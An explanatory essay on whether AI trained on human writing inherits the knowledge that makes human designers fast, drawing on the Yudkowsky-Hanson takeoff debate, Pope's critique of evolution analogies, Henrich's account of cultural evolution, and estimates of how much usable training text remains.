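# Whether AI trained on human writing inherits the knowledge that makes human designers fast

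## Natural selection, human design and AI compared

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. That text includes much of what engineers, scientists and craftsmen have learned over generations, and human designers start from the same knowledge. Forecasts about AI depend a good deal on whether inheriting this knowledge will make AI a faster designer than people, and by how much. People who expect AI to be enormously faster often begin by comparing human designers with natural selection.

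### Two ways of finding a design

Natural selection starts from variation that arises without regard to what the organism needs. Genes mutate, and in sexual species the parents' genes recombine. Most mutations do nothing useful, but a few leave their carriers with slightly more offspring. Those few tend to spread until the whole population carries them, which biologists call fixation.

Natural selection is slow and unreliable at spreading even helpful mutations. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring than average in a population of N. Its chance of spreading to the whole population (fixation) is about 2s, and fixation takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations if it happens. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies these formulas in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000. It has a 6% chance of reaching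 fixation, which would take 768 generations.

Many useful mutations can spread at the same time, so the 768-generation delay for one change is a poor measure of total output. The delay matters when gene B helps only in the presence of gene A, because selection doesn't favor B until A is common. If a machine has a hundred parts, each useful only after the one before it has spread, the total delay is about 77,000 generations, or a million and a half years for a species that breeds every twenty years. This is a rough estimate, and it leaves out the time before each mutation appears.

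Natural selection also cannot look ahead. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, and one turns inside ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main energy-carrying molecule, but Yudkowsky counts only a handful of cases in known biology. A half-formed wheel of living tissue is useless to the organism, and selection cannot carry a lineage through a series of useless stages to reach a useful one.

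Human designers have foresight and access to what other people have already found. A wheelwright can picture the whole wheel, notice that the axle will bind, and change the drawing before cutting any wood. Wheelwrights also usually learn the trade from others, including which timber splits, and have old wheels to measure. Comparisons of speed usually don't separate these two advantages, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

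### The extrapolation to AI

Yudkowsky's blog post *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008) was an early and influential version of the argument from evolution to AI. It was part of a long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would change the world. Yudkowsky treated natural selection and human intelligence as two cases of optimization, meaning the ability to hit a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. Randomly assembling car parts will almost never produce anything that rolls, let alone a car, so a process that reliably produces cars is optimizing strongly.

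On this common scale, human design is far faster than natural selection. According to Yudkowsky, selection needs hundreds of generations for even a small change and millions of years for a complex new design, while a programmer can produce a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The 2013 report described a graph of the order created per unit of time over Earth's history, in which the line jumps once when life begins and again when human designers arrive. The simplest version of the extrapolation adds a third jump, on the reasoning that AI will outpace human design by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), as human design outpaced evolution.

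Yudkowsky also argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would escape a limit on natural selection and human science. In both, the process that makes improvements stays much the same, apart from a few exceptions such as the origin of sex or the invention of writing. The cats that selection produces do not change how selection works, and scientists build on earlier science with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Each improvement such an AI made could make the next one easier to find. In a comment on Hanson's *AI Go Foom* (2008), Yudkowsky compared the change to a labourer with a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed rises in proportion to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. An AI too weak to improve itself would get nowhere, much like a chimpanzee with instructions to redesign its own brain.

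None of this shows how large the third jump would be. Yudkowsky called the 2008 argument "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. The 2013 report went only a little further, placing early AIs somewhere between natural selection and people, and sufficiently advanced AIs beyond people on the same scale. The word "likewise" in the simple version is a large addition to these claims.

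Analogies of this sort are also easy to find. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts a later round of the argument and uses an old joke name, "reference class tennis", for the way each side answers one analogy with another. One side cites the quick evolution of humans from apes, and the other cites the slower Industrial Revolution. In that exchange, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a better objection to the evolution analogy. He argued that chimpanzee evolution was hardly selecting for technology, so a small change could bring a sudden leap in it, whereas AI companies are already trying to make their systems useful and would soon find a gain that easy.

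### What the designer inherits

A rival explanation for the speed of human design is that designers are fast largely because they inherit a knowledge stock, meaning everything useful that a society has found out and kept in writing, tools, practices and trained people. The programmer who builds a machine of a hundred parts in an afternoon relies on a programming language, a compiler that turns programs into machine instructions, libraries of finished code, a chip with billions of transistors, and years spent learning how to use them. Without these, the same person would be just as clever but would not have the machine by evening.

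*Optimization and the Singularity* already contained the elements of this explanation. Yudkowsky observed that a cat learns all its life but its learning is lost when it dies, whereas people pass skills on through language and writing. The disagreement is over how much credit this transmission deserves. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives it nearly all the credit and roughly estimates that culture advances 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

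Hanson leaned toward the same view in a reply posted the same day as Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky had named writing and science as the inventions that changed the pace of human history, but Hanson thought this was wrong at least about farming. Few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. He found it more plausible that farming began once people had gathered enough separate tricks for managing plants and animals that they could live in one place. He concluded that an AI system, too, might have full power to rewrite itself and still lack the wisdom to do it usefully.

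By 2013 Yudkowsky took the objection seriously enough to argue both sides of it. If people outdo chimpanzees mainly because they can pool what they learn, then the great gain came from crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once. On the other hand, chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, so the individual brain must matter too. People may also have only just crossed the threshold, since they have to talk, listen and go to school, while AIs could copy a skill whole. Yet the step from no pooling to a little might matter far more than the step from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky was "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds lie in the past, but conceded that raw growth records can hardly confirm or refute such claims. The concession seems right, and it is a reason to separate the two things that a growth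 record mixes.

### Level effects and rate effects

Let K(t) stand for a designer's usable knowledge after t years, K₀ for the amount at the start, and r for the amount that the designer adds in a year. Then

K(t) = K₀ + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t),

which comes to K₀ + rt if r stays the same from year to year. An advantage that comes from a larger K₀ is a level effect. An advantage that comes from a larger r is a rate effect.

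Two hypothetical engineers are equally able, and each works out 10 new results a year. One has a modern library and starts with 10,000 usable results, while the other starts with only 100, from memory. A third engineer has the library and works twice as fast. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that successors continue at the same pace.

| Engineer | Start | After 10 years | After 1,000 years |
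|---|---|---|---|
| No library, 10 results a year | 100 | 200 | 10,100 |
| Library, 10 results a year | 10,000 | 10,100 | 20,000 |
| Library, 20 results a year | 10,000 | 10,200 | 30,000 |

After ten years, the engineer with the library knows about fifty times as much as the one without and can build things the other cannot attempt. Both have discovered the same amount in that time, though someone who counted finished bridges would conclude that the first was a much faster designer. The third engineer does discover things twice as fast, but after ten years this has produced a lead of only 1%. A faster rate of discovery can eventually make up for the lack of a library. An engineer without one who added 20 results a year would catch up with the ordinary engineer with a library after 990 years.

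The example is too simple, because r may depend on K. A library usually helps its owner find new things as well as use old ones. If each year's additions are proportional to the stock, the engineer with 100 times the knowledge also adds 100 times as much a year, and the level effect becomes a rate effect, as in Yudkowsky's wheelbarrow example. But r could also fall as K grows, if the easy discoveries come first and only hard ones remain. Which of these holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by field.

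Fast improvement can also be misleading. Yudkowsky pointed out that China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%. China was catching up by importing knowledge that others had already worked out, which it could do easily, so its faster growth didn't show that it was better at producing new knowledge. Similarly, when an AI system's abilities rise steeply from one version to the next, part of the gain may come from filling K₀ from human sources, and that part slows as the sources run out.

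### How a language model comes by its knowledge

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a piece of text, usually a whole word if the word is common and part of one if it is rare. After "water boils at 100 degrees", a good model puts most of the probability on "Celsius" or a near equivalent. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers that start out random.

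Pretraining is the first and longest stage of setting those numbers. A computer runs through an enormous collection of text, and at each point compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. A model that has picked up regularities such as the boiling point of water predicts textbooks better than one that hasn't, so these adjustments tend to build them in, even though nobody enters them as facts.

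*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* records that Hanson, in his debate with Yudkowsky, praised the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who had concluded that AIs learned slowly "mainly because they know so little". Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a huge base of everyday knowledge that people coded by hand. The aim was for a machine to eventually know enough to read for itself. Pretraining is a way to raise K₀ in the formula within months, without the hand-coding.

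Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces many attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a person or a checker, meaning anything that can tell good answers from bad without a human, such as the rules of a game, a suite of software tests, or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The answers that pass need not appear in any human text. Reinforcement learning can therefore contribute to r, though some of its effect is to make a model more reliable at things it had already learned in pretraining.

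This leaves the questions of what AI inherits, how fast it can then add to the stock of knowledge, and whether its additions last. Pretraining can draw only on the part of that stock recorded as text, code, formulas and data, and much of what the wheelwright knows was never written down.

Even one of the bolder recent forecasts implies a much smaller speed advantage for AI over human designers than human designers have over evolution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, which is a twentyfold speed-up if "a few" means five. A species that breeds once a year needs 768 years to spread a single 3% improvement, about 280,000 times as long as the day Yudkowsky's programmer takes to finish something far more complicated. Both figures are rough and they measure different things, but they differ by four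 orders of magnitude.

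## Accumulated culture as the cause of the human speed-up

If people design faster than natural selection mainly because they inherit knowledge, such inheritance can't make AI faster than people by a similar factor, because pretraining gives AI much the same knowledge. Pope argued this in a 2023 essay criticizing the idea of a "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly grow across many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. AI safety researchers who expect such a moment often point to human history, in which evolution produced a brain that learned much faster than evolution could. They suggest that training an AI might likewise produce something inside it that learns much faster than the training does.

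Pope's essay won first prize in a contest that the foundation Open Philanthropy ran, and it drew several long replies, including Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*.

### Learning that outlives the learner

Pope starts from a contrast between cats and people much like Yudkowsky's. Each generation of animals learns throughout its life, through many billions of small changes to its brains, but this learning is lost when that generation dies. The next generation inherits only the slight shift that natural selection has made in the mix of genes. Unlike other animals, humans pass on some of what they learned.

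Pope then estimates what this difference is worth. Suppose that a brain updates itself twice a second, which Pope considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years contain about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes roughly 1.26 billion updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. If one in 10,000 of the brain's updates reaches the lasting stock of culture, the result is

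2 × 630,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 126,000

cultural updates for each genetic one. Pope rounds this to 100,000.

On this account, the human take-off did not require a sudden improvement in the brain. Brains had been improving gradually and could already learn an enormous amount, but this mattered little while nearly everything an individual learned was lost at death. Once humans began to pass on a small part of what they learned, progress sped up by several orders of magnitude.

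AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model, so they don't waste learning on that scale. To do so, they would have to train millions of small models from scratch, delete them all, and keep only a slight adjustment to the design of the next batch. OpenAI used smaller models to prepare for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 of the computation. Pope doubted that all the tuning together used as much computation as the final training run.

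Each new leading AI model starts from random numbers and reuses none of the computation that went into the last one. Pope argues that this wastes little, because each model uses several times as much computing power as its predecessor. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest. Reusing all of that computation would save about a tenth of one training run, which is tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

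Pope concludes that forecasters should stop citing human evolution, even as an illustration, when they estimate how fast AI will improve. He thinks AI progress might still become very fast, but for reasons specific to AI.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had reached a similar view by late 2021, when he and Yudkowsky discussed the argument that AIs will take off because humans did, by biological standards. Ngo had once found the argument fairly compelling, but he had come to think that part of the human take-off came from a sharp cultural shift that "won't be present when we train AIs". Yudkowsky answered that other factors would be present in AIs and absent in humans. For example, an AI's operators might run more of it, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Ngo replied that developers then found it difficult to make use of extra computing power once a model had finished training. That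 is much less true now that models reason at length before they answer and developers run many copies on one problem. Yudkowsky's factor therefore deserves more weight than it did in 2021, but it is a separate argument that the human take-off does not support.

Yudkowsky also drew a looser lesson from the human case: complicated histories tend to contain thresholds, so the history of AI will probably contain some odd ones too. Ngo expected fewer of them, because people will do whatever AIs can't yet do. Early humans had no such help, and Ngo argued that their rise would have been more gradual if another intelligent species had taught them its culture.

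### How much the 100,000-fold figure can bear

Pope's figure depends heavily on the guess about how much culture keeps.

| Share of brain updates that culture keeps | Cultural updates per genetic update |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.3 |

Culture comes out ahead in every row, so the direction of the result is fairly reliable by this way of counting, but its size is highly uncertain.

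Counting updates also treats them all as equal. Remembering where the keys are counts as a brain update, and so does working out how to smelt copper. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more than a genetic one, because the brain seems to use a better learning method, but gives no measurement. The keys example suggests that a great many brain updates are worth very little. A genetic change that spreads through a species has at least survived a trial in thousands of bodies.

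One update per generation is also a low estimate for evolution, because selection acts on a whole population and can change the frequency of many genes at once. If it made useful progress on a thousand genes in each generation, the ratio would fall from 126,000 to 126. On the other hand, the ratio counts only one brain, and including the rest of the tribe would raise it. But those brains learn mostly the same things, such as how to walk, so the number of discoveries doesn't grow in proportion to the number of brains.

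Similarly, culture can keep knowledge without adding to it. When a woman learns to tan hides from her mother and then teaches her daughter, she preserves K, the stock of knowledge in the earlier formula, but r, the yearly addition to it, is zero. Speed depends on the share of updates that are new, useful and kept, which could be far below one in 10,000.

A rough check against history suggests that Pope's number is more plausible as a picture of how much learning was going to waste than as a speed that culture ever reached. Homo sapiens appeared about 300,000 years ago and lived by hunting and gathering until about 12,000 years ago, when farming began. If culture had advanced 100,000 times as fast as genes throughout those 288,000 years, the period would have equalled almost 29 billion years of biological evolution, about twice the age of the universe.

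### Animals that also pass on what they learn

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, considered Pope's account of evolution somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass information to their young in several ways besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Mothers pass on useful microbes and hormonal signals, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit emphasized mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal do the same. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey's cortex, which seems a large share to devote to copying others. If any species that could pass on its learning stood to gain so much, it is strange that monkeys, which had a way to do so, gained so little.

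Kulveit added in a comment under the essay that, by the same reasoning, every other species that learns a lot from its parents should have built a civilization. One reply was that most of these channels carry very little. Young animals can benefit from a dam without learning how to build one, and can copy a movement without learning why it works. Pope answered that animals already pass on as much as their channels can carry. Each generation learns about as much from its elders as the one before did, which gives the species a constant advantage over what its genes alone would provide (the level effect described earlier). Human culture could carry more with every generation, which produced a rate effect.

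This is a good answer, but it changes the argument. If other animals also pass on what they learn, that ability alone can't be what set humans apart. Something let the knowledge humans passed on keep growing, and it could have been language, larger groups or a better brain. One commenter imagined meerkats that passed on everything they knew to their young, and guessed that they would live like ordinary meerkats but be perhaps 30% better at it. If that guess is roughly right, a species also needs a brain that can discover a lot worth passing on.

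Kulveit suggested another possibility, that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution itself. Ideas and practices spread from brain to brain, and an idea will spread like an epidemic if each copy produces more than one new copy on average. Once some ideas crossed that threshold, a second evolutionary process was running, much faster than the genetic one, and it led to developments such as fire, symbols and trade. Early humans may have had plenty of capacity to pass ideas on and lacked only the first ideas that would catch on. A tiny change could then have had an enormous effect by raising the average number of new copies from slightly below one to slightly above it.

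Kulveit objected that nobody knows whether this is what happened, and that Pope's advice to ignore evolution makes sense only if somebody does. This seems a fair reply to the strong version of Pope's conclusion. It counts less against the weaker claim that a forecaster can't simply assume AI will speed up as humans did, since an event that nobody understands is a poor basis for a forecast in either direction.

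Kulveit also doubted that AI had already gained the full benefit. In 2023, someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, open a new conversation and find that the model had retained nothing. In that respect, the model in use resembled Pope's animals, whose learning dies with them. But much less was wasted, because most of the computation in a language model's development went into training, which leaves a lasting result, whereas an animal loses nearly everything its brain has done.

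### Why the big accelerations came late

The dates are hard to reconcile with any theory that has a single bottleneck. Homo sapiens spread out of Africa about 55,000 years ago. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world from about 12,000 years ago, writing followed some 6,000 years later, and modern science is only a few centuries old. If humans had lacked only the ability to pass on learning, the largest accelerations came long after they acquired it. One of Pope's commenters argued that Homo sapiens was at first only a moderate improvement on its relatives, and that farming is a better candidate for the real break. The commenter suspected that brains had kept reorganizing in the meantime, in ways that fossil skulls would not show.

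Compounding could account for part of the delay, since exponential growth is nearly invisible for a long time and then becomes obvious. Better ways to spread knowledge could account for more. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints several years of their arguments, including Hanson's explanation of the three great accelerations (the arrival of humans, farming and industry). Hanson thought that all three came mainly from better ways to spread innovations. Whatever first set humans apart made their ability to support a larger population grow faster, without immediately increasing it. Science, similarly, required no change in the brain, and Hanson suspected that people had tried something like it many times before enough of them were in contact to keep it going.

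Hanson's version fits the dates better than a single switch from no culture to culture. It is also less reassuring about AI than Pope's. If the spread of knowledge has already sped up several times, AI could speed it up again, even though AI training starts with the benefits of the earlier improvements.

### Brains and culture evolving together

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of human power to culture, but he doesn't treat the brain as fixed. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* retells part of his account of how hunters in Tierra del Fuego made an arrow. To fasten the feathers, the maker took sinews from the back of a guanaco, a relative of the llama, and worked them smooth and thin with water and saliva. The arrowhead, bow and quiver each took further work. The reviewer doubts that a clever Fuegian reasoned all this out, because clever European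 explorers should then have been able to do the same. The process is usually called cultural evolution, though the reviewer thinks Henrich explains how it works little better than anyone else does.

Henrich also cites comparisons between young children and young apes. Across a range of mental tests, the children did not do much better than the apes, except on tasks they could solve by copying someone, where they did far better. Humans also copy the methods of people who seem skilled or respected, often without knowing why those methods work. This is useful when a method has many steps and nobody knows which ones matter.

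On Henrich's account, the benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks only up to a point unless there is a stock of know-how for it to learn. But building up that stock takes large brains, and most species never get past this start-up problem. Henrich suggests that human ancestors did so because they came down from the trees. Living on the ground freed their hands and made it easier to watch others and pick up tools others had left behind. Predators forced them into larger groups, and lasting bonds between mates produced more relatives to help raise slow-growing children. After that, more know-how favoured brains that were better at learning it, and those brains built up more know-how. Henrich calls this part of the story speculative.

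The loop makes it very hard to separate the ability to innovate from the ability to absorb culture. An adult who solves a hard problem today uses methods learned from other people, and a brain that evolved among people who had such methods to teach, so testing the person without the methods would not isolate a pre-cultural intelligence. Kulveit similarly argued that although children now absorb far more than young chimpanzees do, selection has had something like ten thousand generations to produce that difference since culture began to shape human lives. The difference therefore does not show that our ancestors were already unusually good at absorbing culture when it began, just as the difference between chihuahuas and wolves does not show that the wolves they descend from were unusually harmless.

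Henrich's account supports Pope's view that the change from accumulating almost no knowledge to accumulating some happened once, and that an AI that accumulates knowledge a little faster than people do would join an economy where people already accumulate it. But the account doesn't support the idea that brains stayed much the same while culture caused the speed-up. Better learners gained more from the same culture, and a machine that learned better still could gain even more.

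### Content and architecture

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated much of this in 2008. Hanson said an AI's power would come mostly from "content", meaning a vast number of separate facts, skills and small improvements. Yudkowsky gave more weight to "architecture", the general design of the mind that learns and uses them. Their test case was Cyc, Lenat's hand-coded knowledge base. Lenat had started Cyc after an earlier program, Eurisko, stalled. Eurisko could modify its own rules and had improved for a while, and Lenat blamed the stall on how little it knew. Hanson expected other serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents if Lenat was right.

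Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a system by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc's statement that Paris is the capital of France would become a link between arbitrary symbols, which Yudkowsky thought was all it had ever been. Hanson objected that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. He added that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability for AI to develop first.

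Language models make the test look less decisive. A model handles every token as a number, so it would have learned just as well if someone had consistently renamed all the words before training. Its knowledge of Paris comes from the relations among a huge number of uses of the word, and Cyc had far fewer relations. Yudkowsky was right that labels aren't knowledge, but enough relations among labels turned out to support a good deal of it.

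In a live debate in 2011, Hanson imagined a group of people with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest. Hanson said everyone else would still outcompete them by using the knowledge that society had built up. Yudkowsky replied with Kanzi, an ape famous for picking up human skills by watching researchers try to teach its mother. Kanzi grew up surrounded by human content but did not become a scientist. Hanson thought this had more to do with how few animals people can domesticate than with how well apes think. His reply explains why apes don't hold simple jobs, but hardly explains why none has made a discovery.

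Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer than these examples suggest, because both expected AI to use human content. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team would find a few key insights and build an AI, which would then quickly absorb a great deal of human knowledge from the Internet. They disagreed about what would be hard to get. Yudkowsky thought one or two architectural insights might be enough, while Hanson thought the abilities of future superintelligences "will come mainly from vast mental content and computational resources".

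A retrospective posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, after language models had learned from much of what people have written, reviewed the debate's predictions. It found Yudkowsky clearly right about Cyc, since no leading AI system needed Cyc's contents. It favoured Hanson on computing power, because Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as capable as a human's, while progress since 2012 had relied on enormous increases in computation.

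The retrospective left open who was right about the value of human content. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at Go without studying human games, as proof that centuries of accumulated Go knowledge were unnecessary. Hanson considered it weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without such knowledge. DeepMind's later program for the more complicated game StarCraft II started from human games. The most general systems relied far more on human material, and the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, listed more authors for its data section than for its architecture section.

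The commenters disagreed with the scoring and with one another. One thought Hanson had clearly won the question of content, because the most useful systems of the time relied so heavily on imitating people and mostly produced no new knowledge. The claim about new knowledge is now out of date. Another thought language models counted against Hanson, because his view seemed to require custom engineering for each skill, while one fairly simple network had learned many skills from bulk text. Yudkowsky later made a similar claim, but the retrospective found no clear prediction of it in the original debate. A third commenter said a prediction may be closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still can't agree how it turned out.

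Lenat claimed that an AI needs to know a great deal, and language models support this. He also claimed that people would have to write the knowledge out by hand in a form of logic, which was wrong. A general learning method could learn it from ordinary text, so architecture mattered too, much as Yudkowsky had said. AlphaGo Zero could do without records of human games because the rules of Go determine the winner exactly and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Most engineering problems have no comparable way to check results and practice, so human content is much harder to replace there.

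## What the written record contains and how much of it is left

If human content is hard to replace in most fields, an AI system's head start depends on the written record, the part of human knowledge that a model can train on. The record is finite, and developers have already trained models on much of the best of it.

### How much public text there is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text comes to about 300 trillion tokens, or roughly 240 trillion English words. Its 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The method comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), which they revised in 2024. It starts with the indexed web, meaning the pages that a search engine can find. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page contains about 7,000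 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues used a range for each number in their calculation and got a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is useless for training. Based on earlier filtering experiments, the researchers estimated that 10% to 40% of it is worth keeping. They also counted repetition as equivalent to having up to five times as much text, because a model learns more from several passes over a page than from one. If a developer keeps a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens, about 100 trillion, and repetition triples their value, the result is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens. The headline figure therefore includes repetition. By the same estimates, 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens are worth using.

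In 2024 the largest disclosed training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, Epoch AI expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), most likely around 2028. The date would come sooner if developers trained smaller models on extra text, as many do because small models are cheaper to run. The estimate was 2027 with five times the most efficient amount of text per parameter, and 2025 with a hundred times that amount.

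An earlier version of the forecast failed. In 2022 the group counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use them up by 2024. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections such as books and papers, so the group multiplied its estimate by five. It multiplied the estimate by another two to five after other experiments showed that repeating text in training does little harm at first.

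The training sets that developers disclosed in 2026 are well below the 2024 trend. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens, and growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought that to about 86 trillion by 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports 17 trillion for an American model, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) about 12 trillion for a Korean one. Epoch AI has also published a faster growth rate, 3.7-fold a year, which would make the shortfall larger. The increase from 15 to 33 trillion in two years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, a training run would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2032, at the late end of the forecast. If growth returned to 2.4-fold a year, it would do so around the end of 2028.

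We can infer little from this about the most capable models, because the companies that make them generally don't disclose the size of their training sets. The disclosed totals may also overstate how much human writing the training sets contain. The firm that prepared Trinity Large's data generated over 8 trillion tokens by machine for a mix of 20 trillion. If all of them went into the mix, Trinity Large was trained on about 10 trillion tokens that people wrote.

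Even so, many researchers write as if the shortage had already arrived. "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck," according to Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. The journalist Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that free, legally usable text of good quality is shrinking fast. The largest disclosed training set, at 33 trillion tokens, is still smaller than the distinct stock of 50 to 200 trillion. Lovelace and colleagues explain that raw text is abundant, but developers now filter it so aggressively that the part they want is small. The makers of Solar Open 2 trained on 10 trillion tokens, raised their quality threshold a good deal, and then trained for another trillion tokens on what remained of the same collection instead of looking for more ordinary pages.

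### Text and knowledge

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people put between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text online in 2024. Almost none of it was new knowledge. If researchers publish three million papers a year and each is 10,000 tokens long, the papers total 30 billion tokens, at most one part in 6,000 of the year's text, and many of them mostly restate earlier papers.

Running out of text is therefore less serious than running out of knowledge. In one filtering experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, training on a whole web collection worked no better than training repeatedly on the best tenth of it. Private text is more plentiful, but much of it is also of little use because it is everyday conversation, such as plans to meet for dinner. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Using all of this text would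 delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and it would be a grave breach of privacy.

Yao probably exaggerates in writing that GPT-4's training set was almost equal to all the knowledge people have ever recorded. Outside estimates put the set at about 13 trillion tokens, under 3% of the indexed web. Most of the other 97% repeats what is in that 3%, so the set's share of recorded knowledge is larger than its share of the text. But some facts are rare. Common facts appear on millions of pages, while a fact about maintaining one type of pump may appear on only two, and a sample of the web could easily miss both.

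Coverage is also uneven. Yao points out that everyday and entertainment material dominates the public web, while medicine, law, industrial work and precision manufacturing are thinly covered. The differences between languages are even larger. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and Beijing has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets for AI. DeepSeek prioritized scientific papers and technical reports for its 2026 models and enlarged its multilingual collection to capture rarer knowledge from different cultures. Nvidia used a model to translate web pages from nine languages into English for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It released 173 billion tokens of recent code for a larger model in the same family, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

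It is hard to say much more about what AI inherits, because developers rarely publish what their training data contains. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examines the documentation for 41 releases of models that outsiders can download. Developers gave the amount of training data for 37 of them, but an adequate breakdown by subject for only three and by language for only two.

In the earlier formula, K₀ is the knowledge a model starts with. A shortage of text means that developers can no longer raise K₀ much by adding more of the web, but it does not reduce K₀. Developers can still try to extract more knowledge from the pages they have.

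### Several passes over the same text

The cheapest way is to train on the pages again. Researchers measure the effect through a model's loss, which is high when it predicts unseen text badly. The simplest version of the law that Lovelace and colleagues fitted is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U.

N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens, R the number of extra passes after the first, and D the total number of tokens the model trains on, including repeats. The other letters are constants the researchers fit to their results. E is the unpredictability that remains in language however good the model is. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more tokens. These three terms make up the Chinchilla law of 2022, which developers have widely used to plan training. It treats every token as new.

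The last term represents the harm from repeating text. With too many passes, a model starts to overfit, meaning it memorizes particular pages and learns less about patterns that hold elsewhere. Doubling the model's size, or halving the amount of distinct text, doubles the harm from each extra pass. In the fuller version of the law, each pass also does more harm than the one before.

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to fit their law. To test it, they used three laws to choose a model size and a number of passes through the text for a given amount of text and computation, then trained a model according to each recommendation. The three were their own law, the Chinchilla law, and a 2023 law by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which repeated text becomes less and less useful but does no direct harm. The table gives the recommended number of passes and the resulting perplexity,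 a measure of prediction error in which lower is better.

| Distinct text and computation | Chinchilla law | 2023 law | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million tokens | 12 passes, 25.3 | 7 passes, 23.9 | 5 passes, 22.9 |
| 500 million tokens | 8 passes, 19.0 | 6 passes, 18.7 | 5 passes, 18.5 |
| 500 million tokens, twice the computation | 10 passes, 20.4 | 7 passes, 19.3 | 3 passes, 17.7 |

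The last two rows show how harmful the mistake can be. With the same text and twice the computation, following the Chinchilla law produced a worse model than before. Under the new law, the extra computation went into a model three times as large, trained with fewer passes over the text.

Better training methods reduce the harm from repeating text. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters toward zero, which makes memorizing harder, and at ten times the usual strength it reduced the overfitting term by about 70%. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, combined strong weight decay with a second training task, in which the model predicts text after some of the preceding tokens have been hidden at random. They estimated that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text, though it required more computation. They also found that larger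 models lose more from a shortage of text.

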